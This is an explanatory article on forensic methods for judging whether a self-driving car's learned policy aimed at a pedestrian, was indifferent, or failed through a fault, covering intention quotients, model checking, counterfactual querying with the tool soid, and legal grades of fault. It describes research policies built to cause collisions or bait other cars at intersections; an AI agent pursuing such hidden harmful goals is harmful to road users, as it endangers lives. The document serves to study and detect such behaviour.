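# Telling whether a self-driving car's policy aims at pedestrians or only fails to avoid them

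## Aiming at a pedestrian, ignoring one and failing to see one

When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, its logs can show how it moved, but they are not enough to establish why. A program built to hit people, one that ignores them, and one that normally avoids them but failed this time can all produce the same few seconds of driving. In the 2020s, computer scientists and legal scholars began to propose ways of telling such programs apart after a crash. Some methods compare how likely a collision was under the car's program with how likely other programs could have made it from the same position. Others test what the program would have done in altered versions of the event. Some critics argue that investigators should look for the manufacturer's intent instead, and others that the law should judge the driving and leave intent aside.

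Most engineering papers on "pedestrian intention", such as *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026), are about whether the pedestrian intends to cross the road, not whether the car's policy aims at pedestrians.

### One crash, four explanations

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case. A car drives along a road with a crosswalk, and a pedestrian decides to cross. A truck parked close to the crosswalk blocks the car's view. Cold weather has made the road slippery, so the brakes are less effective. The car hits the pedestrian.

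The program may have been an aiming policy, one that acts to cause the collision. Such a policy need not involve any hostility to pedestrians. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, describe a car that, perhaps for insurance fraud, causes crashes with other cars when it has the opportunity. It avoids any traffic violation that could not be explained away, and it drives on when no opportunity comes up.

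The policy may instead have been indifferent, meaning that its behaviour does not depend on whether a pedestrian is there. A car with such a policy would have driven through an empty crosswalk at the same speed.

A careful policy, one that acts to avoid pedestrians, can also lead to this crash if another part of the car fails. The perception software may have missed the pedestrian or put her in the wrong place, or a bug may have corrupted the command to the brakes. Judson and colleagues analyze a similar medical case, where a decision tree that is itself correct gives the wrong health risk for a patient because the surrounding code uses it incorrectly, an error nobody could find by inspecting the tree alone.

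The accident may also have been unavoidable, if nothing the car could do would have prevented it once the pedestrian came out from behind the truck. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a clear instance from simulation. Across three sets of test routes, one of the paper's policies hit a single pedestrian, whom the simulator had placed on the road so close to the car that it had very little time to react. The crosswalk crash is less clear, because whether it counts as unavoidable depends on how far back we look. A prudent driver slows down before a crosswalk that a truck hides, so a collision that nobody could have prevented in the last second may have been easy to prevent ten seconds earlier.

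### Driving policies and reward functions

A driving policy is the rule that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write it by hand ("brake if an object ahead is closer than the stopping distance") or have a program learn it. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for learning by trial and error, the program drives in a simulator. After each step, a formula called the reward function gives it a number, and the program adjusts itself to maximize the total.

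Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, publish their reward function in full. A simulated car gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches on its route. If it hits another vehicle, it loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient that the software draws at random between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with C at 1 loses 2 points, the reward for eight waypoints. With C at 0.05 it loses 0.1, less than half the reward for one waypoint. A collision also ends the drive only when C is 0.5 or more, so a car with a lower coefficient takes the penalty and goes on collecting rewards.

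The Tartu group varied the coefficient to fill the simulated streets with different kinds of driver. Some put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore collisions and concentrate on staying in the middle of the lane. All run on the same trained network, which takes the coefficient as an input. An investigator who had the network but not the coefficient's value would not know which kind of driver had been in control.

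Indifference can also result from oversight. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that leaving an outcome out of a reward function "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Giving the outcome too little weight has nearly the same effect. They used published reward functions for learned driving to compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Of the nine functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

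These were research projects, one of them a racing game, and the result does not describe cars on sale. One argument for a mild collision penalty early in training is that a harsh one can teach a policy that drives badly to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. Even a heavy penalty may be crude. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest version as subtracting a fixed amount if a collision occurs and otherwise giving zero. A car that narrowly misses a pedestrian therefore scores the same as one that stays well clear.

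For a policy to aim at pedestrians, its reward function would have to reward collisions or something they bring about, not just omit a penalty for them. Ordinary carelessness is therefore more likely to produce indifference than aiming, and a method that confuses the two will go wrong in the cases that matter most.

### The crosswalk as a Markov decision process

To calculate anything about a policy, researchers need a model of the road it drove on. They usually use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function P that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. A policy π assigns an action to every state.

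In the crosswalk model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a state records the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, how slippery the road is, and whether a truck is present. The car moves at 0 to 5 metres per second and can brake, accelerate or coast. On dry road, braking reduces its speed by 1 or 2 metres per second, with a probability for each. On the slippery stretch, braking may not slow the car at all. The pedestrian moves a metre in any direction or stands still, and is more likely to use the crosswalk and keep clear of the car. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. Some states, called collision states, count as hitting the pedestrian. Software can compute the exact probability that a given policy will reach one, and the paper's test for intent is based on that probability.

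However, the model describes the actual street rather than what the car believed about it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation, because acting with intent involves believing that the act will serve the purpose. The limitation matters for the careful policy with a perception fault. If the software has lost the pedestrian, the car drives as though the road were empty, and its actions in those states can exactly match those of an indifferent policy.

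### The legal grades of fault

Criminal law has long sorted harms by the state of mind behind them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template statute by the American Law Institute, uses four grades, which England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, traces into the law of twenty-five US states. For a result such as a death, section 2.02 defines them as follows:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
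- Knowledge: the person is aware that the conduct is practically certain to cause the result.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk, and the failure to perceive it departs grossly from the care a reasonable person would take.

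Civil courts also use the word negligence, and there an ordinary lapse of care is generally enough.

English law and much legal theory distinguish direct from oblique intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, matches direct intent to purpose and oblique intent, roughly, to knowledge. The textbook case of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He knows the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, though killing them is not his purpose.

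Direct intent covers means as well as ends. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt an official. By the same reasoning, a car that hits someone for the insurance money intends the collision. The outcome also doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends the death if he kills his target.

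| Explanation of the crash | Nearest grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming policy | Purpose (direct intent) | Poor odds of success would not lower it |
| Indifferent policy | Recklessness | Knowledge (oblique intent) if a collision was practically certain; negligence if the risk never registered |
| Careful policy with a fault | None for the policy; perhaps negligence for its makers | Recklessness if the makers knew of the fault and released the car anyway |
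| Unavoidable accident | None | Negligence if a reasonable driver would have slowed down earlier |

The indifferent policy, whose output never varies with the pedestrian's position, is the hardest to match to a legal category of fault. Recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk, and such a policy does not disregard the pedestrian in any ordinary sense. The closest it comes to disregard is when the car's perception software gives it her position and it doesn't use it. If the policy never receives her position, negligence fits better, but only whoever left that input out can be called negligent.

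A human driver's mental state can affect the criminal charge, the damages and the insurance cover. *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* classifies a purposeful or knowing killing as murder, a first-degree felony; a reckless killing as manslaughter, a second-degree felony; and a negligent killing as negligent homicide, a third-degree felony. A reckless killing is also murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". In civil cases, intent can justify punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. The defendant may also lose insurance cover, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured expected or intended.

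### Whose intent

The *Model Penal Code* applies these rules to natural persons and, where relevant, corporations, and it defines an act as a bodily movement. A driving policy is not a person and makes no bodily movements, so the rules do not apply to it. In the Code, "designed" also has the same meaning as "purposely", so calling a car designed to hit people means accusing somebody of having had that purpose.

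Intent in a crash could lie with the policy, the people who built it, or the company that put it on the road, and the answer can differ for each. Suppose an engineer sets a low collision coefficient to get some bad drivers into a simulation, as the Tartu group did, and that setting ends up in a real car by mistake. The policy is indifferent, the engineer meant no harm, and the company was at least careless in its checks.

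Someone who uses a self-driving car as a weapon is guilty in the same way as anyone who commits a crime with a tool, as Ashton notes. The case is harder when a program learned its harmful behaviour without instruction from anyone, because there may be no guilty person. Judson and colleagues group programmers, vendors and owners as the program's "controller" and hold that the controller should be held accountable for it. They leave open how far the program's intent should count as evidence of the controller's intent.

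These researchers attribute intent to the policy in a functional sense. A system has functional intent towards an outcome if it behaves as something pursuing that outcome would, which doesn't imply that the system has or lacks a mind. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) explicitly sets aside whether machines have consciousness or free will.

One reason for the choice is that a learned policy contains no explicit record of its goals. Older AI programs often had one, so an investigator could read the intention off the code. The other reason is that courts already judge people's intent from outward evidence. In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s, the trial judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, so they had to decide the defendant's intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

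Ashton draws a different lesson from the same remark, because an algorithm can be inspected. If it computes the probability of a collision before it acts, an investigator can observe that figure directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. But many learned policies do not explicitly predict the results of their actions, and for those the driving may be most of the evidence.

The functional notion has its own problems. Judson and colleagues accept that words like "intent" can lead people to credit machines with a morality and common sense that they lack. Behaviour can also be misleading. A program acting at random might happen to drive exactly as an aiming policy would, and a program that does aim may do it badly because its training stopped too early or it was also pursuing other goals. For these reasons, Cano Córdoba describes degrees of evidence of intentional behaviour and does not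 claim to detect intent itself.

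## Measuring intent by the chance of a collision

For any moment before a crash, the crosswalk model can give the probability that the car's policy will lead it to hit the pedestrian. It can also give the highest and lowest probabilities that any comparable policy could have produced from the same position. Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intent when the policy's probability is close to the highest and the lowest is far below. Such a car keeps a collision nearly as likely as possible when it could have made one unlikely, which is how it would drive if its policy aimed at the pedestrian.

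### Computing the three probabilities

The calculation needs a probabilistic model checker, a program that works out how likely an outcome is in a model that involves chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure with a children's board game. The players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A die decides most moves, but when it shows a basket, the player chooses which fruit to take. The model checker first lists every position the game can reach, about 22,500, with the probabilities of moving from one to another. It then solves equations to find the highest possible chance of winning, and can also return the choices that achieve it. At the crosswalk, the pedestrian's steps and the slippery road take the place of the die, and the car's policy makes the choices.

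The probability of a collision in an MDP depends on what the car does. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, each state has a definite probability, P, of eventually leading to a collision. P is 1 in a collision state. In every other state, P is the average of its values in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is.

To find the highest probability, P_max, the software calculates that average for every available action and keeps the largest. For the lowest, P_min, it keeps the smallest. Suppose braking slows the car with probability 0.8 and makes it skid with probability 0.2. The lowest collision probability the car could then achieve is 0.05 if it has slowed and 0.5 if it has skidded. The average for braking is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the average is 0.4 for coasting and 0.7 for accelerating, P_min in this state is 0.14.

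Each state's figure depends on the figures of other states, so the software has to calculate them together. The usual technique, value iteration, starts with 1 for every collision state and 0 for all the others, then repeatedly applies the averaging rule to every state. After ten rounds, a state's figure is the probability of a collision within ten steps, and with more rounds it rises towards its final value. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes two alternatives, linear programming and policy iteration, but most tools use value iteration because it works better on large models. Its results are approximate, though some newer variants guarantee how close they are to the exact values.

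For the crosswalk, the researchers used *TEMPEST*, a model checker that Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) had built for preventing accidents. TEMPEST creates "shields", programs that monitor a robot or vehicle and block actions that are too likely to end in a crash. To do this, it must calculate how safe the vehicle could still be after each possible action. An investigator needs much the same calculation after a crash to determine to what extent the car could have avoided it.

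P_max and P_min also depend on which policies are in the comparison set. If it included every possible policy, P_min would often come from a car that never moves, making an ordinary car look dangerous by comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore leave out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They do not need to add policies that remember past states or choose actions at random because, as Cano Córdoba notes in his thesis, policies that always take the same action in a given state can reach both extremes.

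### Intention quotient and scope of agency

If the investigators' model were exactly right, a perfect policy that aimed at a collision would have P equal to P_max. The 2023 paper starts from this definition, under which any lower value of P counts as evidence against intent. However, a policy that aims at a collision may fall short of P_max because it does so badly, or because its developers trained it in a different model of the world from the one the investigators use. For example, the developers may have used a simulator with continuous motion, while the investigators use a grid of one-metre squares.

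The researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no test with two numbers. The **scope of agency** is the amount of influence the car had over the outcome:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

The scope of agency is 1 when the car could have guaranteed either a collision or no collision, and 0 when nothing it could have done would have changed the chance of one. It depends on the road, the pedestrian and the comparison set, but not on which policy controlled the car.

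The **intention quotient** is the position of the car's own policy within that gap:

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient of 0 means the policy made a collision as unlikely as any policy in the comparison set could, and a quotient of 1 means it made one as likely as possible. If the scope of agency is 0, the quotient is undefined.

The following figures are invented, and cover three moments before a crash.

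| Moment | P_min | P | P_max | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Car reaches the slippery stretch | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Just before impact | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

The collision is most likely just before impact, but the quotient is 0 at that point because no policy could do better by then. When the pedestrian steps out, the collision is less likely but the quotient is 0.75, because a careful driver could have reduced the risk to 5% and this policy left it at 65%.

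Investigators could instead ask whether the policy was trying to avoid the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba proves that the scope of agency would be the same and the quotient would be 1 minus the original. For example, a policy with a quotient of 0.75 for hitting the pedestrian has a quotient of 0.25 for avoiding her.

### From single moments to a whole drive

A crash is a sequence of states, which the researchers call a trace. They define a trace's scope of agency as the plain average over its states. In the example, that is (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.37.

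For the intention quotient they use a weighted average, with each state's scope of agency as its weight, so that moments when the car had more influence count for more. This simplifies neatly. Multiplying a state's quotient by its scope of agency cancels the denominator and leaves P − P_min. The quotient for the whole trace is therefore

sum of (P − P_min) / sum of (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is the collision risk the policy added above the unavoidable minimum, as a share of the most it could have added. In the example, the policy added 0.60 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.78 out of a possible 1.10, so the quotient is about 0.71.

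An unweighted average of the three quotients would have been 0.55, because the zero just before impact would have counted as much as the 0.75 at the start. The weights give a policy little credit for braking when braking can hardly help. Cano Córdoba discusses a similar invented case, in which the policy stays close to P_max until the final state, and calls the late change "too little and too late to exonerate the agent".

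The researchers' traces also include the collision state, where all three probabilities are 1. Adding this state to the example would lower the average scope of agency from 0.37 to about 0.28. The quotient would stay at 0.71 because the state adds nothing to either sum.

Investigators set three thresholds for reaching a verdict from the two numbers. In the crosswalk experiment, the minimum scope of agency is 0.5, and the upper and lower limits for the quotient are 0.75 and 0.25.

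- If the scope of agency is at least 0.5 and the quotient is at least 0.75, there is evidence of intentional behaviour.
- If the scope of agency is at least 0.5 and the quotient is at most 0.25, there is evidence of non-intentional behaviour.
- In all other cases, there is not enough evidence.

The invented trace gets no verdict because its scope of agency is too low and its quotient of 0.71 is just under the upper limit. The agency requirement means that this test can't be used to accuse or clear a car that had almost no influence over the outcome.

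Cano Córdoba calls the three values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says everyone with a stake in the result should ideally agree on them beforehand. A stricter standard of proof would require stricter thresholds.

The same averages can be calculated for any set of states, so the analysis doesn't require a crash. An auditor could average the policy's behavior over every state within a certain distance of a collision. This also reduces the work, because the auditor can ignore the parts of the model where no pedestrian is nearby.

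### Commitment

An average over a trace doesn't show whether a policy kept up its behaviour or changed it partway through. Cano Córdoba's thesis adds a definition of commitment to deal with this. The idea comes from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who in 1990 explained intention in terms of persistent goals, which an agent keeps until it believes it has achieved them or never can.

The thesis replaces the beliefs with probabilities. A policy is committed to a collision if, from some point in the trace onwards, its intention quotient stays at or above a chosen level, δ_I, in every state where the outcome is still open. The outcome is open when P_max is above a small number, δ_B, and P_min is below 1 − δ_B. A committed policy may therefore stop pursuing a collision once one is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

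The result can depend heavily on δ_B. In the same three invented moments, with δ_I at 0.7, a δ_B of 0.05 leaves the outcome open just before impact, because P_min is 0.90 and the cut-off is 0.95. The quotient there is 0, so the policy isn't committed. If δ_B is 0.15, the cut-off drops to 0.85, so the collision already counts as settled at that moment and the moment is excluded. The first two moments have quotients of 0.75 and 0.90, both above δ_I, so the same policy is now committed.

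The definition of commitment also doesn't limit how late the starting point can be. If it can be the final state of a crash, when the collision has already happened, every policy that crashes counts as committed. Investigators would have to require a starting point at which the car could still have changed the outcome. None of the experiments uses commitment, and Cano Córdoba suggests it for future work on longer drives.

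### Adding counterfactual scenarios

A single crash often gives too little evidence, especially if the car had little influence over it. In that case the researchers create variations of the real event, called counterfactual scenarios, and repeat the calculation on each. They propose three ways to do this.

The most laborious method is to ask an expert which alternative scenarios to examine. A crash investigator might want to know what would have happened if the car had been going more slowly, if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or if the road had been dry. Someone then has to translate each question into a trace in the model.

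A second approach automates most of this. An expert divides the model's variables into those that define the event and those that describe the surroundings, and sets a range for each of the surroundings. Software then picks new values within the ranges. In the thesis version, the car and the pedestrian keep the same positions and speeds at every step, while the road surface or the parked truck may change. The 2023 paper is looser and would also allow changes to the car's speed. (The two texts use opposite labels. The variables to change are "integral" in the paper and "peripheral" in the thesis.)

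Each new trace must still end in a collision, and every step in it must be physically possible in the model, though the car's policy need not have chosen that step. Suppose the real car braked on the slippery road for a second without slowing down. On a dry road, braking in the model always reduces the speed, but coasting could produce the same step, so the trace remains valid. The software then calculates what the car's policy would do from each state along the trace onward.

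The third option needs the least human judgement. It uses a mathematical distance between states and accepts any valid trace that stays close enough to the real one at every step and ends in a collision. Some of these distances can be derived from the model alone by comparing how states behave, but they take a lot of computing, and it is hard to explain why two states count as close.

Whichever approach they use, the investigators add the new traces in batches. After each batch they average the scope of agency and the intention quotient over all the traces so far, including the real one. If the averages meet the thresholds for a verdict, they stop. Otherwise they add another batch, until they reach a limit set in advance.

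### The crosswalk experiment

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the procedure on the crosswalk crash from the previous section. They wrote both the crash and the car's policy by hand. Under this policy, the car drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can.

Both the paper and the thesis define a collision in the experiment as any state in which the car is within 5 metres of the pedestrian along the road *or* within 5 metres across it. Read literally, this definition includes a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the same lane, so the "or" should presumably be "and". Even with "and", a car that passes 4 metres from the pedestrian counts as having hit her.

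On the real trace alone, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency 0.18. The policy stayed close to P_max, but P_max and P_min were so close together that this meant little. The researchers then generated counterfactual scenarios, five at a time, by changing the following features of the scene:

- **Slippery stretch:** it ran from 20 to 45 metres along the 60-metre road. In the variations it could start anywhere from 10 to 30 metres and end anywhere from 35 to 55.
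- **Slipperiness:** the real value was 2.5, and the variations ranged from 1, a road that is not slippery at all, to 4.
- **The pedestrian's boldness:** this ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 around a real value of 0.5. At 0 she would never step within reach of a car, and at 1 she would ignore cars completely. The researchers call it the "hesitancy factor", although a higher value means less hesitation.
- **The truck:** it could be present or absent.

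The results with counterfactual scenarios are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.03.

| Traces, including the real one | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | – |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, both numbers met their thresholds, and the procedure correctly found evidence of intentional behaviour. The scope of agency nearly tripled, while the quotient rose only from 0.73 to 0.84. The policy had looked much the same from the start, and the extra scenarios mainly added situations where the car had a real choice. The scope of agency was highest when the slippery stretch was short and mild, the pedestrian was bold and the truck was absent.

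The verdict was narrow because the scope of agency only just reached 0.5. The analysis took a little over five minutes on an ordinary Intel Core i5 processor, though a model this small needs little computing power.

### Three policies compared

The researchers then ran the same analysis on two more hand-written policies: a cautious driver, and a reckless driver that ignores the pedestrian's position and is therefore indifferent. The analysis of all three policies starts from the same crash, even though the cautious one might never have driven that way. This is possible because calculating the quotient only requires knowing what a policy would do from each state onwards.

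| Policy | Traces | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic hitter | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Reckless driver | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious driver | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The hitter is the policy from the earlier test. Its figures differ slightly from the 0.84 and 0.50 reported there because those were averages over five runs. The scope of agency varies between the rows only because the software sampled different scenarios for each policy.

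The three policies are almost impossible to tell apart on the real trace. The road was so slippery, and the truck hid so much, that a driver trying to hit the pedestrian and one trying to avoid her had nearly the same chance of a collision. In a scenario with a high scope of agency, the policies' collision probabilities differ clearly. Cano Córdoba and colleagues show one such scenario next to the real crash, which is enough by itself to distinguish the three policies.

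The cautious driver's quotient of 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian is the same as 0.86 for avoiding her, so the evidence that this driver was trying to avoid her is as strong as the evidence that the hitter was trying to hit her.

The result for the reckless driver remained inconclusive. Its scope of agency was the highest of the three, so the car had considerable influence over the outcome, but its quotient settled at about 0.53, midway between the thresholds. More scenarios would probably not have changed that. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba suggests that intermediate values like this can indicate recklessness or negligence.

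The scores match what the researchers designed each policy to do, but the researchers also designed the crash and the street. Cano Córdoba presents the experiment as a demonstration and says a more thorough validation would need human subjects. People would judge how intentional different driving looks, and researchers would compare those judgments with the scores.

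## Inferring intent from what the car would have done otherwise

Calculating an intention quotient requires a model of the street. The tool soid starts from the driving program instead. An investigator gives it the program's code and the log of a crash, then uses it to find out what the car would have decided in a different situation. Judson and colleagues, who built soid, compare this to cross-examining a driver in court, except that each answer comes with a proof.

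### Turning the driving program into a formula

Nobody could run a driving program on every possible input. Symbolic execution avoids the problem by running it on symbols in place of numbers. Take an invented program with two rules. If the other car is signalling right, go. Otherwise, go only if that car is more than 20 metres away. The software starts with the signal s and the distance d as unknowns. Each time it reaches a test, such as whether s is "right", it checks which answers are possible. If both are, it follows both branches and records the condition for each. This program has three paths:

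- s is "right": the car goes.
- s is not "right" and d is more than 20: the car goes.
- s is not "right" and d is 20 or less: the car waits.

Joined with "or", these lines make one logical formula that covers everything the program can do. A real program has too many paths to list, so soid restricts the inputs to the situations the investigator is asking about and follows only the paths those inputs can reach.

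The formula then goes to an SMT solver, software that checks whether any values of the unknowns make a formula true. The solver covers all possible cases at once, where a tester might try a few thousand. Investigators can use it to answer three kinds of question. Suppose a crash log shows that the other car was signalling right from 15 metres away.

- **Did the car go?** The solver uses the logged values, and the answer is yes. This confirms that the program chose to go, and that the car did not roll forward because its brakes failed.
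- **Might the car have waited if the signal had been different?** The solver looks for one case in which it waits, and finds it when s is "left" and d is 15.
- **Would the car have gone whatever the signal?** The solver looks for an exception. The same case is one, so the answer is no.

Let φ describe the situation, Π the program and β the behaviour. The answer to a "would" question is yes exactly when φ ∧ Π → β is true for all values, and the answer to a "might" question is yes exactly when φ ∧ Π ∧ β is true for at least one set of values. Neither formula includes what actually happened, so the answer doesn't depend on it.

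Each answer goes into a list of proven facts, along with any example or exception the solver found. The investigator reads it, chooses the next question, and continues until the list is long enough to support a judgement. Judson and colleagues leave it to people, not soid, to decide which questions matter, when to stop, and who is to blame.

The tool also deals only with the car's decision. It holds the surroundings fixed from the chosen moment, so investigators don't have to model how the pedestrian or other traffic would have reacted. They can also alter the scene without explaining how it could have come about, which the researchers compare to waving a magic wand. Because soid doesn't model those reactions, it can prove that the car would have braked, but investigators still need such a model to prove that braking would have prevented the crash.

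### Three cars at one intersection

Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash between two cars. The car under investigation reaches an intersection where another car has the right of way. The other car has its right turn signal on, so it seems about to turn. The first car enters the intersection, the other car goes straight, and they collide.

The researchers trained three versions of the first car with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The code around the learned part was the same for all three, and only the reward function differed:

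- The **standard** car loses heavily for a crash and gains from speed. It pays nothing for taking the other car's right of way if the move is safe.
- The **impatient** car gains from speed and from finishing its route, and a collision costs it nothing.
- The **pathological** car gains 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing.

The standard car corresponds to the careful car in the crosswalk example, the impatient car to the indifferent one, and the pathological car to the one that aims, though the victim here is another vehicle. All three drove into the intersection in the same way, so the researchers proposed two questions to tell them apart. Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay where it was? Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn? A driver who wants a collision might wait in the second case to lure the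 other car out.

| Car | Could a different signal have made it wait? | Would it have waited after arriving first? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

Those are the answers the researchers expected. The results were as follows, with the times for an ordinary workstation.

| Question put to soid | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time per car |
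|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4 seconds |
| With any signal, might it have waited? | Yes | No | No | About 8 seconds |
| With any signal and the other car in a range of positions, might it have waited? | Yes | No | Yes | 140 to 280 seconds |

The experiment's position question is looser than the one planned, because it varies the turn signal as well as the other car's position. As a result, the standard car also waits in some cases, so its answer is "yes" where the plan predicted "no". The two questions still separate the three cars. The answers are both "yes" for the standard car and both "no" for the impatient car, while the pathological car has a "no" to the signal question and a "yes" to the position question. That last "yes" must depend partly on the other car's position, because changing the signal alone would not have made the pathological car wait.

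A car can wait for reasons other than baiting, however, so an investigator would have to look at the scenario the solver returns before calling the behavior baiting. In this experiment the reason is known because the reward function directly rewards baiting, giving the pathological car 10 points for each step it spends stopped at the entrance to an empty intersection while other cars are waiting to enter. The researchers then asked a question designed to find this behavior, whereas an investigator with an unfamiliar car would first have to think of the right question.

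The position question is slow because it covers a continuous range of values. The number of paths through the program rises from 3 to 19, and most of the extra time goes into symbolic execution. Adding a third car outside the intersection created no new paths, but it roughly doubled the time for the signal question, to about 16 seconds. Proving that a car would always move took about as long as finding a case where it would not. Judson and colleagues attribute this to the questions being narrow, since checking a whole program in advance is usually much harder.

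The tool also assumes that the log is accurate, that the code it analyses is what ran in the car, and that the program always responds to the same input in the same way. The learned part of these three cars was simple, and soid has not yet been extended to deep neural networks.

### A pedestrian hidden by a truck

Judson and colleagues also sketch a crash more like the one at the crosswalk. A pedestrian walks against the signal at an intersection, behind a turning truck that hides her from a self-driving car. An automated system that monitors the intersection mistakes her for a cyclist and warns the car about one. The car's own sensors soon identify her correctly, but too late for the car to avoid hitting her.

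The investigator asks four questions. Did the warning make the car brake? Would a warning about a pedestrian have made it brake harder? Did it brake harder when its sensors detected her? Would it have braked less if the sensors, like the warning, had reported a cyclist? If the answer is yes to the first three and no to the last, the car seems to have braked enough for a cyclist, who would have cleared its path sooner, and much of the blame falls on the system that sent the warning. If only the third answer is yes, the wrong label made little difference, because the car would have ignored a correct warning too.

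The same approach can show that a policy is careful even when a perception fault hides it. The investigator replaces the faulty input with a correct one and checks whether the car would have braked, as a careful policy would, or driven on, as an indifferent one would. The crosswalk model can miss this difference.

### Outcomes as reasons

Inferring a car's intent from what it would have done otherwise requires a rule. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that outcome been guaranteed under it.

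For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure of getting the money without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. But if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect.

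"Just as good" refers to the agent's utility, a number that measures how well things turn out by its own standards. A reward function is one way of setting such standards. If the agent follows policy π and could have followed π′, the condition is

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have produced it

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill. If one of these outcomes were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, but require the smallest set that would remove her reason to give. This excludes outcomes she doesn't care about, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

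The rule needs a similar restriction to handle chance. Suppose a spy sends a submarine false directions towards a minefield, but the message gets lost and the submarine happens to go there anyway. The spy didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever message the spy sent. So the rule counts only the circumstances in which the action changed the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that nobody can intentionally cause an outcome, in this sense, without believing that their decision affects it. Their proof also gives a quick check, because it shows that a policy can't intend a collision that has no effect, direct or indirect, on anything the policy values.

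All this depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't intend to kill the person in front of him.

### Where the definition comes from

The central idea appeared earlier, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper describes the world as a set of variables linked by equations, so that one can trace how a change to one variable affects the others. An agent intends to affect a variable if, were that variable guaranteed to take the value the agent's action would give it, some other action would be at least as good. Of the values the agent thinks possible, it intends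 to bring about the one with the highest expected utility. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives or dies, and intends the patient to live.

Ward and colleagues object to the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. They imagine an app that chooses videos to keep people watching. It does best when a user falls asleep with it running, but it can't influence who falls asleep. Under the older rule, the app intends the viewing time it gets from sleeping users, but not the time it gets by choosing addictive videos. The newer definition reverses this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had themselves noted that when success is unlikely, people tend to say that someone "hopes" for the best result, not that they intend it.

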